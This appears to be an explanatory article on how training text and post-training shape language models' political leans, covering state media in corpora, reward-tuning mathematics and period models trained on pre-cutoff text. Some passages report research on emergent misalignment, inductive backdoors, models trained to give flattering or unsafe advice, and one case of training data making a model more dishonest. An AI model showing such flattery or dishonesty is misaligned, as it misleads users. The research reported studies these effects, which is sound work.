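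In the congestion charge example, suppose that government departments wrote 600 of the 1,000 passages and that 90 per cent of theirs favour the charge. Drivers on internet forums wrote the other 400, and 40 per cent of theirs favour it, which gives the original 70 per cent overall. A user who asks about "the proposed road-user levy" is using wording that would rarely appear on a drivers' forum. If that wording makes a departmental continuation 95 per cent likely, about 88 per cent of the model's continuations will favour the charge. If another user asks in forum slang that reduces the likelihood of a departmental continuation to 10 per cent, the figure falls to 45 per cent, and the two users would get opposite impressions of the same model.

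Language can have an especially strong effect because news and argument in different languages often come from different countries. A question in Greek makes passages by Greek writers more relevant, along with their assumptions about what needs explaining. This may help explain why Amayuelas and colleagues found that the position of a model's neutral text depended more on the language of the request than on which model was used.

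Post-training creates its own links between wording and behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an assistant that had learned from its training examples to reject some claims about inventions. When a question followed the style of those examples, the model tended to reject its premise even if the premise was true. When the researchers placed other text before the question, the model rejected fewer true claims as that text got longer, even if the text consisted of more rejections. The model had apparently learned to reject the premise of a short question with no text before it. People often test models with such questions, so they may find habits that are weaker in longer conversations.

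### Text as evidence about its author

The wording of a text is also evidence about who wrote it. A reader who sees *colour* and *fortnight* will guess that the writer is British, and will expect British views on other subjects too. Similarly, a model that can infer an author's nationality, age and politics from earlier words will have a lower loss, because these traits affect what comes next.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, shows that a model's assumed author can change sharply without any training. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a series of harmless questions and answers containing biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. After about ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler. Its alignment score on unrelated questions, roughly a measure of how well its answers agree with human values, fell from about 92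 to about 53.

If each fact multiplies the odds of one author over another, the change should be this sudden. As an illustration, suppose the odds of the unusual author start at one to a thousand, and each fact is four times as likely to come from that author as from an ordinary assistant. The probability of the unusual author is then 6 per cent after three facts, about 51 per cent after five, and 94 per cent after seven. Berczi and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve of this kind fitted their results well, though the fit does not prove that the model carries out this calculation internally.

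Training can have the same effect, which then persists without any prompt. The best-known example comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) that the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects other than birds. Betley and colleagues tried six such datasets in all, including one of city names. The side effects ranged from imitating a particular era to showing a pro-Israel slant.

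A model trained on old bird names could learn a narrow rule, to use old names for birds and otherwise answer as before. Or it could learn that the author of its answers lives in the nineteenth century and therefore uses the old names. Both lessons fit the training data equally well because every example is about birds, so only a question on another subject, such as what year it is, can reveal which one the model learned. One explanation for why the model learned the broader lesson is that pretraining had already linked old bird names to a whole style of writing and thinking, so a small adjustment to the assumed author was easier to learn than a new exception for birds.

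*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested whether training a model on slanted answers about economics shifts its political viewpoint on other subjects. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions, and another model supplied right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and asked them about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer moved 0.19 to the right after the right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after the left-leaning training. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved.

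Less political training material also shifted the model's views. Right- and left-leaning answers to 62 practical questions, on topics such as pricing and portfolio allocation, produced about three quarters as much shift as the more political material. Training on a hundred conversational answers moved the model right on other subjects if they recommended country music, and left if they recommended pop and hip-hop. Training on the tastes of a classical music snob moved it right on some topics but left on the environment. The model might have picked up the opinions of an imagined professor, since a general turn to the right would not produce that combination.

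Other results fit the idea of an inferred author less well. When Graham and colleagues asked the models to choose between physical directions, those with right-leaning training chose right and starboard more often than before, and those with left-leaning training chose them less often. The choice between east and west did not change. A political persona does not explain a preference for starboard, and Graham and colleagues suggest that a shallow association between words may be responsible. The balanced answers also moved the model to the right of where it had started, because they were balanced by a standard that the original model did not meet.

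GPT-4.1 assigned most of the scores. Judge models from three other families gave almost identical rankings, though all the judges could share a political lean. On OpinionsQA, an outside set of survey questions, the shifts were in the expected directions but small. The partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect was also weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas.

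Such side effects are not hard to produce, but people have trouble predicting them. Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and it found 6,575 of them. Machine learning researchers who read some of these datasets predicted the effect correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model. Because the search selected for surprising effects, these figures don't measure how often ordinary training data has such effects. Ye and colleagues mention one commercial case, in which training data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

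Narrow training changes a model's answers to some questions more than others. Much of the evidence on how far its effects spread comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar test questions were to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the less malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve settings.

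How strongly a model learns a narrow lesson also affects how far that lesson spreads to other topics. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one topic and tested them on others. After a standard statistical transformation, the rate of bad answers on the training topic predicted the rate on another topic along nearly the same straight line for different models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so a developer who used those settings to reduce the spread would also weaken the intended lesson. Updating only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice at a similar level of learning on the training topic, but it made little difference for flattery.

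In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at the instructions that accompany training examples. They trained 120 models to each show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under instructions that cast the model in various roles. Habits learned as "a helpful assistant" spread widely to other roles, while those learned in a role unlike the model's usual one were more likely to stay there. For Qwen3-4B, one of the two models they started with, the correlation between the role's distance from the usual one and the narrowness of the effect was 0.72.

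These experiments all started with models that had already learned from many kinds of author. A model pretrained on a narrow corpus has learned from fewer kinds. If almost all its text comes from books published in the nineteenth century, the most likely author of any answer is someone who published a book then, and the model needs no unusual training to produce that voice. This does not establish whether the assumed author stays the same from one question to the next.

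### How post-training can sharpen a lean

In a common form of post-training, a model produces answers, and people or other models give each one a score, called the reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely but penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The goal is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

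*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution step by step. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This is possible only if the reward minus β times log(tuned probability/base probability) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the rule:

tuned probability is proportional to base probability × exp(reward/β)

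*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that the same exponential form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. For language models, this form means post-training multiplies the odds that pretraining produced, so the base model is still part of the result.

The model that favours the congestion charge 70 per cent of the time does so at odds of 7 to 3. If favourable answers earn a reward exactly one β higher, tuning multiplies those odds by about 2.72, and the model favours the charge 86 per cent of the time. An advantage of two β raises this to about 95 per cent. Sampling from the tuned model at a temperature of 0.5 further raises the 86 per cent to about 98.

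Raters can also reduce a lean. If they preferred the opposing answers by one β, the model would favour the charge only 46 per cent of the time, and a preference of 0.85 β would produce an even split. If they scored both views equally, the split would stay at 70:30, because neutral raters preserve whatever lean the corpus created.

A view missing from the corpus is much harder to recover this way. If the base model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the view needs a reward advantage of nearly seven β to appear in half the answers. If the base probability is zero, no reward can raise it. In practice, the problem starts earlier, because raters can't reward an answer the model never produces. Developers can get around this by adding text that contains the view, but they first have to notice that it is missing.

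A small β magnifies small preferences. Suppose raters give one view an average of 0.51 and the other 0.50. With β at 0.01, that gap equals one β and raises the preferred view's share from 70 per cent to 86. With β at 0.001, the gap equals ten β, and the model gives the preferred view practically every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers must tune it carefully.

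Training can also fall short of the optimum the rule describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In theory, a model trained with such rewards should keep the base model's proportions among acceptable answers. But a model can learn to repeat one acceptable answer far more easily than to reproduce the whole range, and when β is small, repeating one answer gets nearly the full reward. The paper therefore predicts that training will tend to collapse toward fewer and fewer answers. If that happened with the congestion charge, the model could end up giving only one view, probably the one more common in the corpus, even if raters accepted both equally.

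## Evidence that the text causes the viewpoint

If a model copies the proportions of its corpus, changing the corpus should change the model's opinions. The ideal test would be to train many large models from scratch on different text, keep everything else the same and compare their answers. Few research groups could afford that, so most have used cheaper methods. Some train a finished model further on additional text. Others measure the political lean of a corpus and check whether the model leans the same way. Still others ask a commercial model the same question in two languages.

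Early experiments used openly partisan text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) continued the pretraining of two small models on left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved toward the text, and the differences affected how they detected hate speech and misinformation. *OpinionGPT* (2023) post-trained a model on Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions, so that users could compare, for example, a liberal's answer with a conservative's. Because the researchers chose the text for its slant, neither experiment could show whether the corpora of ordinary models contain enough slanted text to affect their answers.

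### State media in the corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues examined that question in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China, where the government controls the news partly by having central bodies such as the Publicity Department send newspapers scripts to print. The researchers identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that appear to follow such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, and called the two collections state-coordinated media.

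The first study searched for wording from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open corpus of cleaned web text with about 189 million documents in Chinese. Software counted a match when a web page and an article shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold; one judged that 85.6 per cent involved copying, and the other 94.8 per cent. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. For pages about soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

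The 3.1 million matches are about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it was copied, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues used the same method to search for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large. Most matched pages share only some passages with an official article, and repeating a passage does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

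Only 12 per cent of the matched documents come from a known government or news site, so most of this text reached the corpus through other sites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media by web address instead. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, all from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets supply 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages. The CulturaX figures imply about the same share for government and news sites alone (12 per cent of 1.64 per cent), which suggests that counting by address misses most of the copies.

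The 136-country dataset covers editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The exact figures depend on how outlets are labelled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the agency behind Voice of America had just been relabelled from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

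The share jumped around 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It jumped again after mid-2024 because independent outlets' pages fell several-fold while controlled outlets' pages changed far less. This drop probably happened because publishers blocked crawlers, which fits what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found about news sites that block OpenAI's crawler.

State media of every sort make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the English pages in each crawl, so the change may have little effect on a model's answers in English. Their share is higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian. State-controlled outlets publish more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian articles. A high share doesn't always reflect government views, since the 7.7 per cent in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent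 broadcasters.

Li and colleagues gave four models some of these articles along with questions about disputed territories, including Crimea. Articles from one claimant's state media moved the answers toward that country's claim, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. No model was trained on the articles, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training on them would have.

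Companies seldom disclose what is in their training data, so Waight and colleagues' second study tested whether commercial models could reproduce state-coordinated text. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such text, gave each model the first ten words and counted how often its completion nearly matched the original. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

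Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might guess how one ends without having seen it. The researchers checked how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44 per cent of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5 per cent of the state-coordinated openings. The official phrases were therefore, if anything, harder to guess, so the models had probably trained on them. However, being able to complete a slogan doesn't mean that a model will favour it in its answers.

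### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study tested whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The last was Chinese web pages with no detected state-coordinated text. All three resulting models then received the same post-training on 6,706 instructions, mostly in English.

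Each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a copy of Llama that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the added text made no difference, GPT-4o should choose each model's answer about half the time. It chose the retrained model's answer almost 80 per cent of the time when that model had been trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, each no longer than 512 tokens.

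A win rate measures how often answers differ in one direction, but not by how much. Some answers differed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 examples of unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system. The version trained on the same amount of scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. GPT-4o also rated each answer individually, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

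The unscripted news is the most important control. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, so some of the effect comes simply from adding Chinese text. But scripted news had more effect than web pages, and more than unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers on similar subjects in the same years. Something about the scripted articles themselves must explain the difference between them and the unscripted ones.

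The matching was rough, though, because it used topics as broad as business and finance or local politics. A scripted article about local politics may well cover a more flattering event than an unscripted one. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the experiment compares two degrees of control. A comparison with a free press might have shown a bigger gap.

The training also differed from that of a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama on the news last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence than text from early on. In a real corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. It was also weaker for questions in Russian, Spanish or Vietnamese than in traditional Chinese or Japanese, which share many tokens with the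 simplified Chinese of the articles. The main result still held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed state-coordinated text in the same way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because a question's language affects which parts of the corpus most influence the answer. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders and institutions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer was originally in, then chose the more positive answer in each pair.

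On average, 75.3 per cent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question. For 191 questions about other countries, the average was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing, although the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese version for some of these questions and the English version for others.

The assistants rated only GPT-3.5. For other models the researchers used model judges, and a statistical correction based on human ratings changed the results little. In comparisons about China, the answer to the question in Chinese won 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the stronger GPT-4o. Among Anthropic's models, it won 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so the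 effect was not just that answers in Chinese were more favourable to every government.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 per cent of the questions, in both languages. This difference between the models was far more consistent than the difference between languages within GPT-4o. It may come from DeepSeek-R1's corpus, its post-training or both.

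The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again favoured China more in Chinese. However, the researchers estimate that only about 1.7 per cent of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations open with a request about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those requests are for an essay or other piece of writing.

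A gap between languages could have causes other than scripted news. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. Censorship, though also a form of state control, would slant the remaining text by deleting criticism. Developers may also post-train their models less thoroughly in Chinese.

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language. In countries where Reporters Without Borders rates the press as less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country and its institutions than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages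 were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

National pride alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since Danes and Norwegians have plenty of it too. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about China and the United States, and it mostly held when they compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. But it is a correlation across 37 countries that differ in wealth, history and much else. Turkmenistan, for example, has an unfree press, but it also has little text online of any kind, so a model has few other sources to learn from in Turkmen.

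Waight and colleagues concede that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". They argue that the influence of state media on training text best explains the six results together, and that seems right. Each rival explanation fits one or two of the studies, but none accounts for all three of the recited phrases, the extra effect of scripted news and the link with press freedom. The evidence lacks a comparison with a commercial model that never trained on state-controlled media. The models in the main studies are also old, although Waight and colleagues repeat some of the tests on newer ones on a companion website.

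### Comparing a corpus with its model

Unlike scripted news, which has an author with a purpose, most political text in a corpus comes from unconnected people who happen to write more on one side than the other. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the combined political lean of such text in the corpora of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these families because their corpora hardly overlap.

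Two language models labelled samples of between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each body of text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Over 90 per cent were neutral, usually because they had nothing to do with politics. Every body of text had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.29.

The researchers then compared the stances in the text with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each political document supported or opposed a given policy. They tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in 72 wordings, so that its measured stance would not depend on how the question was asked.

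| Text | Used to train | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
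| Ranked answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

The stances of the final OLMo 3 assistant also correlate with the ranked answers at 0.93, and the average of all seven correlations is 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that the stances of a model and its text rise and fall together perfectly. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers.

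The average correlation of 0.88 falls short of proof because each correlation is based on only eight pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.7, and plausible values for Falcon 2 range from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven correlations also come from versions of a single model, OLMo 3.

The choice of issues also makes agreement more likely. The left usually supports about half of the eight policies and opposes the others, so any left-leaning model will tend to correlate with any left-leaning corpus, including one it wasn't trained on. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably have matched Pythia's corpus nearly as well as its own. The results show that web text and the models trained on it lean the same way, but they can't establish that a particular model got its lean from its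 own corpus.

Using language models as classifiers adds another uncertainty. On human-labelled news articles, the classifiers identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the ones they missed as neutral. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than the measured ratios. The classifiers were also trained on web text, much like the models under test, so the comparison would miss any assumption that this text made all of them treat as neutral. Ceron and colleagues partly addressed this by counting news articles by the outlet's known lean instead of using a classifier. In the three corpora they could check this way, left-leaning outlets again supplied more articles.

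Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause. They also don't argue that a corpus should contain equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. Their ratios measure departure from an even split, which is only one possible baseline.

A model's views can also be compared with public opinion, which they might match as closely as they match its corpus. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already surveyed at least 1,500 Americans on each case. In one case, 77.4 per cent of Republicans but 29 per cent of Democrats agreed with the court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

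Xu and colleagues asked eight models about each case 30 times. They also searched five corpora for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B score each document from 1 to 5 for its support of the court's decision. The answers from two versions of OLMo, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, correlated with the scores from their own training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans, and a further test confirmed that they were closer to the corpus than to any of these groups. The corpora didn't match the public's views well either.

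Thirty-two cases are a better sample than eight issues, but the correlation of 0.63 is weaker and accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between cases. The study also has the same difficulty in linking a model to its own corpus. GPT-4o correlated with Dolma too, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what it trained on. Of the eight models, only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues examined. BLOOMZ, which trained on many languages, matched none of the corpora.

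The extra test was necessary for Llama 3 70B, which correlated with its approximate corpus at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, a difference small enough to be chance. The model also scored the documents, so its own lean could have affected both sides of the comparison. Human annotators who scored a sample agreed with it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

### Pretraining or post-training

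Researchers also disagree about which stage of training produces a political lean. Several studies attribute the lean to post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base models with assistants in three families, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. After post-training, the models were as consistent as strong partisans. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) similarly found base models near the political centre and assistants to the left of them, though none was extreme.

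These results may reflect the questionnaires as much as the models. Base models often don't answer the question, and *Only a Little to the Left* reports large uncertainty in its base-model scores for this reason. Suppose a base model would support a policy in 80 per cent of the essays it wrote, but follows the questionnaire's format only one time in five and otherwise agrees or disagrees at random. It would then agree with the policy 56 per cent of the time and look almost neutral.

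Questionnaires can also misrepresent an assistant's views. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that an assistant gave balanced accounts of several views in response to all 84 political prompts, although partisan patterns remained inside the model after post-training. Most studies that report a left lean make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. The lean may therefore partly reflect which side a model picks when it has to choose. It could still do harm, because some people use models to choose between options.

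Ceron and colleagues could examine OLMo 3 more closely because its developers released the text and the model from each stage of training. They found that the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on all eight issues, but more weakly, and on two issues its stance was not statistically significant. The correlation between text and model rose only slightly, from 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model to 0.96 after training on example conversations. These results suggest that pretraining set the direction of OLMo 3's lean and post-training strengthened it.

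Text may still explain the increase, because the example conversations are also text, and their left-leaning documents outnumber the right-leaning ones by 6.29 to 1, compared with 1.77 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus. Political documents in the post-training text are more one-sided but rarer, averaging about 2.5 per cent against 5.4 per cent in pretraining. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the earlier OLMo models and their post-training text, but this is weak evidence against one, because the example conversations covered only 15 of the 32 court cases and the ranked answers only 10.

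Post-training can also create a preference that the base model lacks. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through the same stages. The model's preference for harmless options was no stronger after training on example conversations than in the base model, but it rose sharply with training on pairs of better and worse answers. A sister model that specialises in reasoning showed no such jump after a similar stage, in which the pairs ranked the quality of reasoning rather than an assistant's behaviour. The content of the pairs therefore seems to matter more than the training method. This preference isn't political, but raters who favoured one party's arguments could presumably create a political preference in the same way.

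Social stereotypes develop differently. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from various points in training. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. This test works even on a base model that can't follow instructions. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then stayed fairly level through post-training. It was also stronger for word pairs that appeared together more often in the corpus, as one would expect if the model had learned the preference from that text.

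Yahia and colleagues found broadly similar stereotypes in models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, probably because the mixtures drew on largely the same web text. They also compared ten models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Overall scores differed by less than four percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by more than 19. Two models can therefore differ on one topic for reasons unrelated to their training text.

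To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training properly, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. Waight and colleagues partly did this in their Llama experiment. Adding scripted news to the pretraining text made the model more favourable to China. Every version had the same post-training, so the slant came from the added text. Translating the post-training instructions into Chinese, without changing their content, then reduced the effect.

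## Models trained only on text from before a chosen year

Period models are the clearest case of limited perspective because much of what their training text lacks is known. Their makers choose the year at which the text stops, and historians have documented what happened next. Nobody outside a commercial AI company, by contrast, can list everything its corpus lacks. A tester can ask a model with a 1913 cutoff about the First World War, and if it answers correctly, either it guessed or later text got into the corpus.

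Researchers train models only on text from before a chosen year mainly to remove hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and that knowledge of the war also affects a model trained on modern text. Hindsight is a problem in tests of forecasting too. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which lets researchers test forecasting with a version trained on no text from the years it must predict.

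The chosen year is only the latest date in the corpus. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) makes this point about talkie-1930, whose corpus ends in 1930 but also includes much older text. Definitions from TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues' model with a 1913 cutoff, also show this mixture. The model defined a train as a line of cars behind a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle with two horses, although railway coaches were common long before 1913.

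A user can sometimes supply what the corpus lacks by including examples in the prompt. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. Most attempts failed, and the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The corpus contained ciphers and arithmetic, though no computer programs.

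### How researchers build them

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. The corpus is large for historical text, but Olmo 3 was pretrained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

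All of this text started on paper, and the software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions performed 30 per cent as well, for the same amount of computing, as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software that uses AI is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into its transcriptions of old pages.

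Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, for about 2.6 passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They kept only Harvard books whose transcriptions scored above 92 for quality. They also built the model's list of tokens from the corpus, since a list borrowed from a modern model would include modern words.

Ranke-4B, from a team led by Göttlich, is a family of models named after the historian Leopold von Ranke. Each has four billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. daily.dev lists five cutoff years for the training text: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher can ask the 1933 and 1939 versions the same question and see whether six more years of text changed the answer.

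Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger version of talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September they still described it as their next step. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. Two models documented in October extend the method beyond English, but both are small. *Lüshi-1840* describes a model with 983 million parameters, trained on classical Chinese. Kocur's largest Polish model has 349 million parameters and was trained on about 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals.

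### How later text gets in

A cutoff reliably excludes later text only if the documents are dated correctly. When a user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of the New Deal laws he signed. This is temporal leakage, in which text or knowledge from after the cutoff gets into a period model. The leaked knowledge was patchy, since the answer dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years late. Levine and colleagues attribute the exchange to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another, but they also report that the larger model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

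Some of these leaks occur because library catalogues often date a journal or series by the year it began, so a filter that relies on the catalogue will accept every later volume. TypewriterLM produced the answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

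Later text also leaks in through additions to old books. Editors add introductions and footnotes, libraries add stamps, and scanning companies add notices. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google".

Developers try to filter out text from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents that contain anachronistic phrases. In an online discussion between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), Göttlich explains that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones. During training, the team also checks that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

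Searching for modern words and dates is an unreliable way to find text written after the chosen year. In the Polish corpus, Kocur found the word for telephone in 72,719 documents, all of them potentially genuine. *Stalin* was a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators called for a Polish people's republic in 1905, decades before the communist state of that name. Transcription software had changed the year 1289 to 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan agreement from 1908 correctly gave 1968 as the year of the final payment. A filter that deleted all such documents would remove real period text, including passages about the future.

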